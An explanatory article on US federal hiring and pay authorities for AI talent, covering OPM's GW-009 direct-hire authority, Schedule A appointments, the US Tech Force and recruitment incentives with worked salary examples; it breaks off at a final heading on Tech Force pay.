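# Direct-hire and special pay authorities for AI talent in the US federal government

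## How federal hiring and pay work, and what OPM changed for AI jobs

Direct-hire and special pay authorities are exceptions to the US federal government's normal rules for hiring and pay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) writes those rules for most of the civil service. In December 2023, OPM approved two hiring exceptions for work on artificial intelligence (AI), and in February 2024 it reminded agencies of pay powers they already had. Both steps carried out President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the more important of the two hiring exceptions remained in effect.

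### The ordinary route into a federal job

To fill a federal job, the hiring agency describes the duties, then assigns the job an occupational series and a grade. The series is a numbered job category, such as 2210 for information technology or 1550 for computer science. The General Schedule (GS), the main federal pay scale, has 15 grades and covers about 1.5 million white-collar employees. According to OPM's *General Schedule*, agencies grade a job by its difficulty, responsibility and required qualifications. A bachelor's degree typically qualifies someone for GS-5 and a master's for GS-9.

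Pay depends on the job's grade and the employee's step within it. Each grade has ten steps, each worth about 3 per cent, and new employees usually start at step 1. Reaching step 10 normally takes 18 years: one year at each of the first three steps, two years at each of the next three and three years at each of the three after that. Promotion to a higher grade raises pay faster, and most employees also receive locality pay, a percentage that varies with the local labour market. Still, by default an agency has little room to raise its offer to an engineer who earns far more elsewhere, because the job determines the grade regardless of who applies, and the top step pays only about 30 per cent more than the bottom one.

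The agency then advertises the job on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site. According to USAJOBS's *How does the application process work?*, an applicant creates a profile, attaches a résumé and often fills in a questionnaire about the occupation. After the announcement closes, the agency checks who is eligible and qualified and sends the best applications to the hiring official, who interviews candidates and chooses one. The chosen candidate gets a tentative offer, and the background investigation begins once they accept it. The offer becomes final only after the investigation is completed successfully. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to hire at 87 days, but this is a rough guide because sources on federal hiring measure the time between different start and end points.

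Direct hire removes the ranking step from that sequence, and the ranking method has changed twice in recent decades. Agencies long used the "rule of three", which limited managers to the three highest-scoring candidates. Nextgov's *OPM implements years-in-the-making update to federal hiring process* (2025) reports that managers frequently rejected all three and advertised again. In 2004 OPM introduced category rating, in which the agency sorts qualified applicants into bands such as good, better and best, and the manager chooses from the top band. A 2010 presidential memorandum told agencies to use it instead of the rule of three. Category rating was in force when OPM issued its AI measures.

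The current system, the "rule of many", took effect on 7 November 2025 under OPM's *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025), and agencies had until 9 March 2026 to comply. Applicants again receive numerical scores, but the manager may choose anyone on the list the agency refers. Before advertising the job, the agency sets the length of that list using a cut-off score, a fixed number of names or a percentage of the ranked applicants. Agencies that don't need to distinguish a score of 97 from a 96 can still use category rating. In *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate Ranking*, Hinton (2026) presented the new method to agencies as a way to draw finer distinctions among candidates while giving managers more candidates to choose from.

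Veterans' preference, the legal advantage that eligible veterans have in federal hiring, works through this ranking. An agency that scores applicants adds points to an eligible veteran's score, and one that uses categories lists eligible veterans ahead of everyone else in their category. Veterans with a compensable service-connected disability of 10 per cent or more go to the top of the whole list, except for scientific and professional jobs at GS-9 and above. One agency commented on the 2025 rule that this was incompatible with fair hiring, and OPM answered that Congress had written the preference into statute. Direct hire can set the preference aside only because Congress also wrote that exception into statute.

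All of this describes the competitive service, the part of the civil service whose jobs agencies normally fill by open competition. Jobs in the excepted service are exempt from competitive examining, and agencies fill them under separate rules grouped in schedules. One of these, Schedule A, holds many unrelated authorities, each with its own letter and number in the regulations. According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, direct hire can cover only competitive-service jobs, because Congress placed it in the section of law on competitive examinations. A person who enters a permanent AI job by direct hire is an ordinary competitive-service employee with the usual year of probation.

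### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Talent Surge

OPM allowed government-wide direct hire for information-security specialists in 2003, and for cybersecurity and a range of science, engineering and mathematics jobs in 2018. On 29 September 2023, a month before Biden's AI order, OPM extended the science and engineering authority and added data science (series 1560) and operations research (series 1515), two of the occupations closest to machine-learning work. The authority now covers grades GS-11 to GS-15 and runs to the end of 2028.

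Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October. Most of it concerned AI in the wider economy, but section 10.2 dealt with the government's shortage of AI staff and gave OPM tasks with deadlines (Federal Register, 2023). OPM (2024) describes what it did about most of these tasks in a fact sheet.

| Deadline | What Biden asked of OPM | What OPM did |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Review the need for government-wide direct hire for AI jobs, and grant it if appropriate | Issued the AI direct-hire authority, 29 December 2023 |
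| 60 days | Consider allowing temporary appointments under 5 CFR 213.3102(i)(3) for staff to implement the order | Allowed them, in the same memo |
| 90 days | Coordinate a pooled hiring action, in which agencies recruit together | Took part in a large joint recruitment of data scientists |
| 120 days | Issue guidance on existing pay flexibilities | Issued the pay memo, 27 February 2024 |
| 180 days | Issue guidance on hiring by skills, for people without the usual degrees | Issued the guidance and an AI competency model, spring 2024 |
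| 180 days | Set up a working group of recruiters and technical experts | Set up the Tech to Gov group, which held job fairs |

OPM issued the hiring memo 60 days after the order and the pay memo 120 days after it. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that by June 2024 agencies had fully implemented all 13 AI management and talent requirements it had selected from the order. The audit measured whether agencies had completed these tasks, which is much easier than hiring people.

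Section 10.2 also created lasting confusion because Biden referred to two different parts of Schedule A in it. He asked OPM to consider opening paragraph (i)(3), a temporary authority, for staff who would implement the order. A few paragraphs later, he told agencies to use "all appropriate hiring authorities", including Schedule A(r), which already existed and allows appointments of up to four years in fellowship and exchange programmes. OPM's December memo covered only paragraph (i)(3).

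The order started a recruitment drive called the AI Talent Surge, which had no staff or payroll of its own. Individual agencies did most of the hiring, alongside three existing technology programmes: the US Digital Service in the Executive Office of the President, and the Presidential Innovation Fellows and US Digital Corps at the General Services Administration. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force coordinated the work and described it in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The White House Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget convened the task force. OPM was one of its six member bodies, and its distinctive role was to supply the rules. OPM's fact sheet listed the launch of the surge among its actions, but credited the task force with having "spearheaded" the joint recruitment of data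 scientists.

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's list of "AI and AI-enabling" roles for the surge included data scientists and software engineers, but also economists, privacy lawyers, programme managers and technical recruiters. This breadth helps to explain why OPM used two hiring authorities, one suited to people who build AI systems and the other to the temporary staff who work alongside them.

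### The two memos: what was new

OPM's main addition was a direct-hire authority for AI jobs, numbered GW-009. Since 29 December 2023, agencies have been able to appoint qualified applicants to AI jobs at GS-9 to GS-15 without ranking them or applying veterans' preference. The authority lasts until 31 December 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. It covers four job series: information technology specialists (2210), computer scientists (1550), computer engineers (0854), and management and program analysts (0343), though analysts are covered only if their work involves designing and developing AI systems.

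Biden had asked OPM to review these series at every General Schedule level, but OPM granted direct-hire authority for only some of those levels. A recruit with only a bachelor's degree, who would typically start at GS-5, still had to go through the ordinary hiring process.

The authority covers parts of four occupations, rather than one AI occupation, because of an earlier OPM decision. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OPM to create an occupational series for AI or update an existing one. OPM concluded that people do AI work in many occupations and that a single series would not suit agencies' needs. When the December memo appeared, Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* reported that GAO had found the requirement still only partly met. Without an AI series, OPM had to define AI jobs by their duties within existing series, and each agency must decide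 whether the duties of each vacancy qualify.

OPM's second, narrower change let agencies use an existing regulation, 5 CFR 213.3102(i)(3), for a new purpose, hiring temporary, non-technical staff to help implement the order. According to Government Executive's summary of the memo, these staff could serve for up to two years and might assess an agency's AI capacity, carry out workforce studies or bring new technical employees on board.

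Accounts from the time are imprecise about both authorities. In its April 2024 report to the president, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force gave the temporary appointments a four-year limit, which is the limit under Schedule A(r). It also listed data scientists and operations researchers among the jobs for which OPM had granted direct hire in response to the order, but OPM had added both in September 2023, before the order was issued.

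Biden had asked only for guidance on "existing pay flexibilities", and OPM's memo of 27 February 2024, *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs* (Ahuja, 2024), added almost nothing new. Kiran Ahuja, then OPM's director, described the guidance as a summary of the tools available to agencies, from recruitment incentives and student-loan repayment to a starting salary above step 1. Agencies could use most of them without asking OPM, for AI staff or for anyone else hard to recruit. They still needed its approval for special pay rates for whole groups of jobs, exceptionally high pay for critical posts, and waivers of the normal limits on incentives.

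The memo connected the old pay powers to the new hiring authority. An agency must show that a job is difficult to fill before it can pay a recruitment incentive, and Ahuja pointed out that an applicable direct-hire authority is enough to show this. GW-009 therefore spared agencies some paperwork on pay but left every pay ceiling unchanged. Raising several of those ceilings would take an act of Congress, and OPM had sent Congress a proposal to do so by April 2024, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. The proposal is fairly good evidence that OPM considered the existing tools insufficient.

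### After the repeal

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of other Biden orders in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under those orders. Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all such actions and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

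GW-009 was reasonably well placed to survive that review. Its legal basis is the statute and regulation on direct hire, which let OPM act whenever it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. OPM had cited the order as the reason for the need, but Congress had given it the power to act. The temporary Schedule A authority was more vulnerable because its whole purpose was to hire staff to carry out the directives of an order that was no longer in force.

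Nearly eleven months later, OPM confirmed that it regarded direct hire for AI jobs as current. In a memo of 17 December 2025, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, OPM associate director Veronica Hinton reminded agencies of the pay and leave tools they could use for technical staff and added that OPM had granted government-wide direct hire for certain AI positions (Hinton, 2025). The memo did not create an authority or mention Executive Order 14110. It referred agencies to OPM's *Pay and Leave Flexibilities for Recruitment and Retention*, a general guide for any occupation, for the details of pay. Its wording on the few tools that need OPM's approval is close to Ahuja's of the year before. The two administrations disagreed about AI policy but offered agencies much the same personnel tools.

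On 27 July 2026, OPM still listed GW-009 with its original expiry date and reference to the revoked order. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* page had the same entry on 24 August.

On 3 August 2026, OPM set a government-wide goal that early-career workers make up at least 33 per cent of hires from outside government (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans*). In October it issued a recruitment plan for 2026 to 2028, which Federal News Network's *OPM issues new strategic plan for hiring at federal agencies* (2026) linked to a wider push for technology staff. By then the government was also recruiting technologists through the US Tech Force, a newer programme whose members enter under Schedule A(r).

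## Getting appointed through direct hire or Schedule A

### Which AI jobs GW-009 covers

An applicant can check from the job announcement that a vacancy is in one of GW-009's four series (2210, 1550, 0854 or 0343) and at GS-9 to GS-15. It is harder to tell whether the duties count as AI work. Hinton (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, gave agencies a test with four conditions:

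- The work fits OPM's definition of AI work, which is designing and developing systems that use techniques such as machine learning.
- The employee does this work regularly.
- It takes up at least 25 per cent of the employee's time.
- The agency would have to require higher-level AI knowledge and skills when hiring for the job.

Computer scientists and computer engineers may have to meet a stricter requirement. OPM's entry for GW-009 has "(Artificial Intelligence)" after both job titles, and Hinton reserved that label for jobs in which employees spend most of their time on AI work.

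GW-009's condition on program analysts (series 0343) excludes the most people. An analyst's work must involve designing and developing AI systems and require the technical competencies that OPM published in July 2023. People who draft a department's AI rules, review its purchases of AI software or brief its leaders may know the subject very well, but they don't build AI systems, so most pure AI policy jobs fall outside GW-009.

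Other government-wide authorities cover some of the technical jobs that GW-009 leaves out. Agencies can hire data scientists (series 1560) directly under the science and engineering authority, GW-007, but only at GS-11 and above. They can use GW-008 to hire computer scientists and engineers who work mainly on cybersecurity, at GS-12 and above. A data scientist applying for a GS-9 job has no government-wide direct-hire route, although a computer scientist doing similar AI work at the same grade does.

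### What direct hire removes and what it leaves in place

Direct hire frees an agency from sections 3309 to 3318 of title 5 of the US Code, which contain the rules on ranking applicants and veterans' preference. The rest of the hiring process still applies. The agency must give public notice of the job and follow the priority procedures for federal employees who have lost or are about to lose their jobs. The new employee must meet the job's qualification requirements, pass a suitability check and serve the usual year of probation. The ordinary restrictions on moving to a different job also apply for the first three months.

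The priority for displaced employees may matter more now than when OPM issued GW-009, because the government cut its workforce heavily in 2025. *Guidance on Executive Order 14356 Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and OPM, sets out how agencies should hire after those cuts. It requires an agency's leadership to approve the opening of a new role and to act as a hiring committee when the agency selects a candidate. Direct hire does not exempt agencies from either step, so an agency with the authority, a vacancy and a suitable candidate may still be unable to hire.

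An agency using GW-009 can choose to offer a permanent, temporary or fixed-term job. A "direct hire" announcement could be for any of these, so applicants should check which one it offers.

### From announcement to first day

An applicant first needs to identify the hiring authority. Agencies must post every direct-hire vacancy on USAJOBS, and OPM tells them to include information about the authority in the announcement. After the appointment, the employee can confirm the authority on the SF-50, the form that records federal personnel actions. The SF-50 for an appointment under GW-009 shows the codes AYM and BAJ.

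Applying early improves a candidate's chances. OPM tells agencies to select qualified veterans "as they are found", as they would any other qualified candidate. Because qualified candidates aren't ranked, this means considering applicants roughly in the order they apply. A strong application sent on the last day may arrive after the agency has found someone good enough.

The résumé can be no longer than two pages. OPM's *Agency Guidance on the Two-Page Limit on Resume Length* set this limit from 27 September 2025 for both competitive and excepted jobs, so it also applies to jobs under Schedule A. An applicant who submits only a longer résumé is ineligible. For each relevant job, the résumé should give the title, the employer, the starting and finishing months and the hours worked per week. NIST, the federal standards institute, warns that its reviewers cannot infer experience from job titles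 or general statements, and advises applicants to answer each experience requirement with a specific example. Fitting this on two pages usually means leaving out earlier jobs that are irrelevant to the vacancy.

Agencies use the résumé to check minimum qualifications, which OPM changed for series 2210 in April 2026. *Competency-Based Qualification Standards for the Information Technology Management Series, 2210*, by OPM director Scott Kupor (2026), replaced two older standards with one based on competencies, such as problem solving. OPM sets the level an applicant needs in general competencies at each grade, on a five-point scale from "awareness" to "expert". The agency adds the technical competencies that the job requires. Nextgov's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026) reported that the new standard has no degree requirement.

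Applicants still need any specialised experience that the job calls for, although education can take its place. OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard Information Technology Management Series, 2210*, a set of questions and answers, is not quite consistent about applicants who fall short on one competency. OPM says in one answer that they are disqualified and in another that the agency "may" treat them as ineligible. OPM also allows an agency to accept someone with exceptional accomplishments if a human resources professional and a professional from the technical field review the applicant's whole background.

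OPM's relaxed standard covers only series 2210. Computer scientists in series 1550 must still have completed specific college courses. A self-taught engineer could therefore be eligible for a machine-learning job that one agency advertises under 2210 but ineligible for much the same job advertised by another agency under 1550.

The application also includes four short essay questions, on the Constitution, government efficiency, the president's executive orders and the applicant's work ethic. They come from the Merit Hiring Plan, the Trump administration's overhaul of federal hiring in May 2025. OPM clarified in spring 2026 that agencies must include the questions in announcements for GS-5 to GS-15 jobs but must let applicants leave them blank. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) told agencies to treat the answers like a cover letter, without scoring them or using them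 as an ideological test. Critics still called the question on executive orders a loyalty test. *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a federal judge, George O'Toole, barred agencies from asking it. O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers already given.

The agency must next assess applicants before sending their names to the hiring manager. OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026) requires at least one assessment tool that doesn't depend on self-rating. Many agencies used to rely on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, and they can still use these to check minimum qualifications. The law behind this change, the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, applies to ordinary competitive examining, but OPM extended the approach to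 direct hire as a matter of policy.

The rigor of the assessment depends on the agency. OPM's examples include coding exercises and technical tests, but also structured résumé reviews, in which assessors score what the applicant has written. An agency would learn much more about an engineer from a good coding test than from a résumé review. In late November 2026, OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* still listed the guidance on assessments, essays and résumés.

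After choosing someone, the agency makes an offer and completes the same vetting as for any other federal job. If GW-009 expires before vetting is finished, OPM generally still lets it complete the direct-hire appointment, as long as the agency sent the written offer on or before the authority's last day.

### The temporary authority after the repeal

Under the temporary Schedule A authority, 5 CFR 213.3102(i)(3), an agency could appoint non-technical staff for up to one year and extend the appointment by one more year. Under the general limits in eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service*, once temporary staff have filled a post for two years within a three-year period, the agency normally may not fill it with another temporary appointment.

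Veterans' preference applies to Schedule A appointments. The Federal Register (2024) notice on excepted authorities reminded agencies that all of these appointments come under part 302 of the regulations, which sets the preference rules for the excepted service, unless OPM grants a specific exemption. Some agencies adopted the Schedule A authority and direct hire together. The Department of the Interior's *Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for example, put both into effect through one personnel bulletin.

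The regulation was still in force in July 2026. Paragraph (i)(3) does not mention AI or the order. It covers "other positions for which OPM determines that examining is impracticable", so OPM can use it for many kinds of work. The repeal undermined only OPM's December 2023 determination. An agency that wanted temporary, non-technical AI staff in late 2026 would have needed a new determination from OPM or a different hiring authority.

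OPM does not appear to have formally ended the AI use of paragraph (i)(3), though the evidence is thin. None of the ten memo titles in OPM's *CHCO Council Latest Memos*, dated September to November 2026, suggests that it did, but the list isn't comprehensive. OPM's yearly notice of excepted authorities wouldn't settle the question either, because it omits government-wide authorities. A better indication of its status is that Hinton's December 2025 reminder to agencies mentioned direct hire for AI jobs but left out the temporary authority.

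The question matters less each month because the appointments are time-limited. Someone appointed the day before Trump revoked the order would reach the two-year limit in January 2027.

### Schedule A(r) and the US Tech Force

Schedule A(r), a separate paragraph of the same regulation (5 CFR 213.3102(r)), did not depend on Executive Order 14110. It covers programmes that draw on a limited pool of applicants, including exchanges that bring experienced practitioners from industry into government.

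That description fits the technology fellowships of 2023 and 2024, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows. But having "fellow" in a job title doesn't prove that the agency used this authority, since the government has other authorities for hiring early-career and temporary staff. Readers can check the announcement or the SF-50 to see which authority the agency used.

The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program*, a bulletin of 30 March 2026, names Schedule A(r) as the hiring authority for the US Tech Force. OPM recruits and screens candidates, and the department appoints the fellows as its own employees. At the time of the bulletin, the department was recruiting software engineers, data engineers and product managers, mainly in series 2210 at GS-14.

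Anyone can register at TechForce.gov and receive links to suitable USAJOBS announcements. Participating technology companies can also nominate candidates, who apply through announcements that don't appear in USAJOBS searches. The department must check industry nominees for conflicts of interest, because a fellow may not work on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer.

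The screening has three hurdles:

1. Applicants take a standardised technical test, such as one from the assessment company CodeSignal.
2. Reviewers check their résumés for minimum qualifications and specialised experience.
3. Candidates attend screening and technical interviews, which they either pass or fail.

Successful candidates then go into categories, with veterans' preference applied, and onto shared certificates, which are lists of people whom one organisation has assessed and any participating agency can hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* says the appeal is that an agency can choose from the list without advertising, collecting résumés or testing applicants itself. CDO Magazine reported that OPM has asked agencies to use these lists in their staffing plans, along with those from the agency-specific offshoots NASA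 Force and War Force.

The initial appointment lasts up to two years, and the department can extend it to a maximum of four. Fellows have no right to another federal job when the appointment ends, and the department can dismiss them earlier for poor performance or because their project is finished. They are otherwise much like ordinary employees, with leave, performance awards and, for appointments of more than a year, health and retirement benefits.

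A fellow who wants to stay can apply for a permanent job, and the agency may be able to use GW-009 to hire them. OPM allows agencies to use direct hire to move a qualified person from an excepted or time-limited appointment into a permanent competitive-service job. But the agency must first give public notice, so it cannot convert its own fellow without letting others apply.

### Choosing a route

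| | AI direct hire (GW-009) | Temporary Schedule A, (i)(3) | Schedule A(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the civil service | Competitive | Excepted | Excepted |
| Who it is for | People who design and develop AI systems | Temporary, non-technical staff implementing Executive Order 14110 | Participants in fellowship and exchange programmes |
| Length | Permanent or time-limited | One year, plus one | Up to four years; Tech Force terms start at up to two |
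| Can the agency rank qualified applicants? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Veterans' preference | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Position in late 2026 | Still on OPM's list at last check, in August | Regulation in force, but its AI purpose has gone | In use for the US Tech Force |

An agency using direct hire can appoint a qualified engineer even if a qualified veteran has also applied, but it isn't supposed to rank the two. Schedule A does allow the agency to sort candidates by quality, provided that it gives eligible veterans preference.

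The ban on ranking matters little when only two people qualify, but an agency with two hundred qualified applicants needs another way to narrow the field. The obvious one is a harder assessment. OPM's guidance leaves some room for this, but it describes the assessment's purpose as finding people proficient enough to do the job successfully. An agency that set the pass mark far above that level would effectively be ranking applicants. For a large pool of strong candidates, the Tech Force method of testing everyone once and sorting those who pass makes more sense.

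An engineer with eight years' experience building machine-learning systems but no degree might find two AI jobs open to direct hire, one in series 1550 and one in 2210, and a Tech Force fellowship at GS-14. She doesn't qualify for the 1550 job because she lacks the required college courses, but she can apply for both of the others. If she wants a permanent post, the 2210 job is the better choice, provided the agency is offering it on permanent terms, and she should apply as soon as it opens. If she is an eligible veteran, the fellowship has the advantage that her veterans' preference counts there, which it wouldn't under direct hire.

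A policy analyst who writes a department's rules on the use of AI has fewer options. The job is probably in series 0343, but GW-009 doesn't cover it because it involves no system development. In 2024 the department might have hired him for up to two years under paragraph (i)(3) to help carry out Biden's order. By late 2026 that purpose no longer existed, and the Tech Force was looking for engineers and product managers. Unless he finds another fellowship that takes policy specialists, he will have to apply through the ordinary competitive process.

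Some policy jobs have also left the competitive service for Schedule Policy/Career, a new part of the excepted service for career jobs that influence policy. The president can place positions in it directly. In a June 2026 memo, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, OPM told agencies to start documenting the positions that had moved. Agencies cannot use direct hire to fill jobs in this schedule, even if the work would otherwise meet the test for GW-009.

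OPM confirmed this in its 2026 *Hiring Procedures for Positions in Schedule Policy/Career*, but argued that the practical effect was modest. For most of these jobs, an agency can design its own streamlined process as long as it advertises the vacancy, uses a valid assessment and selects on merit. OPM is right that such a process could be nearly as quick as direct hire. The main difference is that the agency must still apply veterans' preference, if only as a tie-breaker between candidates on an unranked list.

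## Building a pay offer, and whether it can compete

Direct hire changes how an agency selects an engineer but leaves her on the same pay scale as other federal employees. Her grade and step set her salary, and the agency can add bonuses, loan repayments and extra leave. The limits below come mostly from OPM's *Pay, Leave, and Workforce Flexibilities for Recruitment and Retention*, the current guide for agencies.

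| Tool | Limit | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting above step 1 | Step 10 of the grade | Agency |
| Recruitment incentive | 25 per cent of basic pay per year of agreed service, for up to four years | Agency |
| Recruitment incentive with a waiver | 50 per cent a year, but no more than one year's basic pay in total | Agency, since 13 February 2026 |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a calendar year, $60,000 in all | Agency |
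| Leave credit for earlier work | Leave builds up faster | Agency |
| Retention incentive | 25 per cent of basic pay for one person, 10 per cent for a group | Agency |
| Retention incentive with a waiver | 50 per cent | OPM |
| Special rates for a group of jobs | Varies | OPM |
| Critical position pay | $253,100 in 2026, or more if OPM's director agrees | OPM, after consulting OMB |

### Grade and starting step

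The grade makes the biggest difference to pay, and a candidate can do little about it because the agency fixes it before advertising. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* gives these annual salaries for the Washington area, including locality pay:

| Grade | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | $70,623 | $80,041 | $91,815 |
| GS-12 | $102,415 | $116,071 | $133,142 |
| GS-13 | $121,785 | $138,024 | $158,322 |
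| GS-14 | $143,913 | $163,104 | $187,093 |
| GS-15 | $169,279 | $191,850 | $197,200 |

GS-15 salaries stop rising at step 6 because General Schedule pay with locality cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political officials. Without that cap, step 10 would pay about $220,000.

A new employee starts at step 1 unless the agency justifies a higher step. OPM's *Superior Qualifications and Special Needs Pay-Setting Authority* allows a higher step if the candidate's skills are significantly better than the job's minimum or more specialised than other candidates' skills, or if the agency needs the candidate's skills for an important mission or programme. Starting a GS-13 employee in Washington at step 10 instead of step 1 adds $36,537 a year. Because the increase is basic pay, it also raises the limit on any recruitment incentive.

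When choosing the step, the agency may not consider the candidate's current salary, past salary outside government or competing job offers, which are usually a candidate's strongest leverage in private-sector negotiations. The agency must consider the steps it gave similar recent recruits, and it can use general evidence such as salary surveys, failed recruitments and staff turnover. Proof of her accomplishments and published salary data for her occupation will help a candidate more than a rival offer.

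An agency cannot use this authority to raise the pay of existing staff, so a recruit may earn more than an experienced colleague in the same job. A separate rule lets the agency match a higher rate that a recruit earned in an earlier federal job, also up to step 10.

### Recruitment incentives

A recruitment incentive is the government's version of a signing bonus. An agency can pay up to 25 per cent of annual basic pay, including locality pay, for each year of service the recruit agrees to, for a maximum of four years. On basic pay of $120,000, a four-year agreement allows 0.25 × $120,000 × 4 = $120,000, or a full year's pay.

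According to OPM's *Recruitment Incentives*, the agency can pay a recruitment incentive at the start of the service period, in instalments, at the end, or in a combination of these. It can also pay before the first day, once the recruit has a written offer and has signed the service agreement. The incentive is not part of basic pay, so it doesn't count towards the salary the government uses to calculate a pension.

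Agencies must explain in writing why a job would be difficult to fill without an incentive. As Ahuja noted, GW-009 is sufficient evidence of this for the jobs it covers. Agencies fill Tech Force jobs under Schedule A(r), so they need other evidence for those. They can write one explanation for a group of similar jobs and review it each year.

OPM's *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers* (2025) loosened the rules on these incentives from 13 February 2026. Agencies no longer have to ask OPM before raising the limit from 25 to 50 per cent of basic pay a year when the recruit's skills are critical to an important mission, project or initiative. The total still cannot exceed one year's basic pay, but a recruit can now receive that maximum in two years instead of four. This suits a Tech Force fellow, whose first term lasts up to two years and whose incentive could otherwise be no more than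 half a year's pay.

The rule also removed the six-month minimum for service agreements. An intern on a three-month agreement can now get an incentive of up to 6.25 per cent of annual basic pay, or 12.5 per cent with a waiver. An agency can also let a supervisor offer an incentive on the spot, within a range the agency has set in advance. That range can extend to the higher limit if the agency has approved a waiver.

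The need for OPM's approval was probably not the main obstacle to bigger incentives. From 2005, when waivers became available, until late 2025, OPM received and approved only 15 requests for recruitment waivers, from six agencies, and it mentioned no refusals. Under the new rule, agencies no longer have to ask, but few did before, and they still pay for the incentives from their own budgets.

### Loans, leave and place of work

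An agency can repay federally insured student loans to attract or keep an employee. It can repay up to $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total. Reaching the maximum takes at least six calendar years, so the benefit is better for a permanent employee than for a fellow. Federal service also counts towards the separate Public Service Loan Forgiveness programme, which cancels the remaining balance on federal direct loans after 120 qualifying payments.

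Federal employees earn annual leave faster the longer they serve, and an agency can count a recruit's relevant experience outside government towards that service. A mid-career engineer can therefore start with more paid leave. Agencies can also still offer flexible working hours.

Telework is the main item from the 2024 memo that no longer applies. Ahuja had recommended telework and remote work as ways to attract staff, including people who lived far from the office. In January 2025 Trump ordered employees back to their workplaces full-time. *Guide to Telework and Remote Work in the Federal Government* (Hinton, 2025) limited exemptions to disability, qualifying medical conditions and other compelling reasons that the agency head certifies. OPM's current guide to recruitment tools leaves out telework. An AI engineer in California will usually have to move to take a job in Washington.

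Once someone is hired, the agency can offer a retention incentive only if it judges that the employee is likely to leave federal service, but she doesn't need another job offer to prove it. For this incentive, the agency may consider what outside employers typically pay for her skills. Agencies still need OPM's approval to exceed the normal limits, because the statute on retention incentives does not let OPM delegate that decision.

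### Pay above the normal scale

Special rates raise salaries for a whole group of jobs. Critical position pay replaces the normal salary and locality pay with a higher rate for individual posts that demand an extremely high level of expertise.

OPM made critical position pay easier to use in August 2026. In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, Kupor (2026) told agencies they could request salaries up to $253,100, the rate for level I of the Executive Schedule, without showing "exceptional circumstances". OPM's director can now approve a higher salary after consulting OMB, whereas the old regulations required the president's written approval. The agency must still supply market data and explain why its other tools would not secure the person it wants.

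OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that only 25 people received critical position pay in 2025, although 15 agencies had permission to offer it for 65 positions. Congress allows up to 800 positions at once. OPM's examples of suitable posts include chief data officers and leaders of advanced research, so a senior AI specialist could qualify, but an ordinary machine-learning engineer probably could not.

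In May 2026 Trump approved up to 400 of the 800 places for staff of investment programmes related to national security, at salaries of up to $400,000. OPM's director may approve similar salaries for AI experts, but no comparable block of places exists for them.

### A worked offer

Take the engineer with eight years' experience and no degree, and suppose that the 2210 job open to her is a permanent GS-13 post in Washington. If the agency offers only the standard terms, she starts at $121,785. OPM's *Calculating Maximum Recruitment and Relocation Incentives for Service Periods of Various Lengths* uses the same salary to show how much an agency could add:

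| Service agreement | Normal maximum | Maximum with a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $30,446 | $60,893 |
| 2 years | $60,893 | $121,785 |
| 4 years | $121,785 | $121,785 |

With a four-year agreement and equal yearly instalments, she would receive about $152,200 in her first year. If the agency also started her at step 10, her salary would be $158,322 and the yearly instalment $39,581, for a total of about $197,900. The largest offer pays 62.5 per cent more than the standard one for the same job, and the agency can make it without OPM's approval.

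She might prefer the whole incentive on her first day, but a yearly limit on total pay can delay part of it. Under federal law, a General Schedule employee's salary and bonuses in one calendar year cannot exceed level I of the Executive Schedule, or $253,100 in 2026. The agency has to defer any excess to a later year. At GS-13 step 1, a full year's salary and the maximum lump sum come to $243,570, just within the limit. At GS-14 step 1, they come to $287,826, so the agency would have to defer $34,726.

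A lump sum also creates a debt if she leaves early, so instalments are safer for anyone unsure of staying. Suppose she receives $121,785 for four years' service and resigns after 18 months. She has earned 18/48 of it, or $45,669, and must repay $76,116 unless the agency waives the debt. The same applies if the agency dismisses her for poor performance or misconduct, or rates her below "Fully Successful". If the agency ends the agreement purely for management needs, she keeps everything it has already paid her.

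The agency must approve the starting step and the incentive before she begins work, and it cannot go back and approve a higher starting step later. OPM's *Recruitment Incentive Waiver Template* sets the same deadline for a waiver. She should therefore get the step, the incentive amount, the payment dates and the length of service in writing before she resigns from her current job.

If she takes the Tech Force fellowship and later wins a permanent post, she will already be a federal employee and generally won't count as newly appointed. The agency then can't offer her a recruitment incentive, except in narrow cases involving time-limited appointments.

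### What the Tech Force pays

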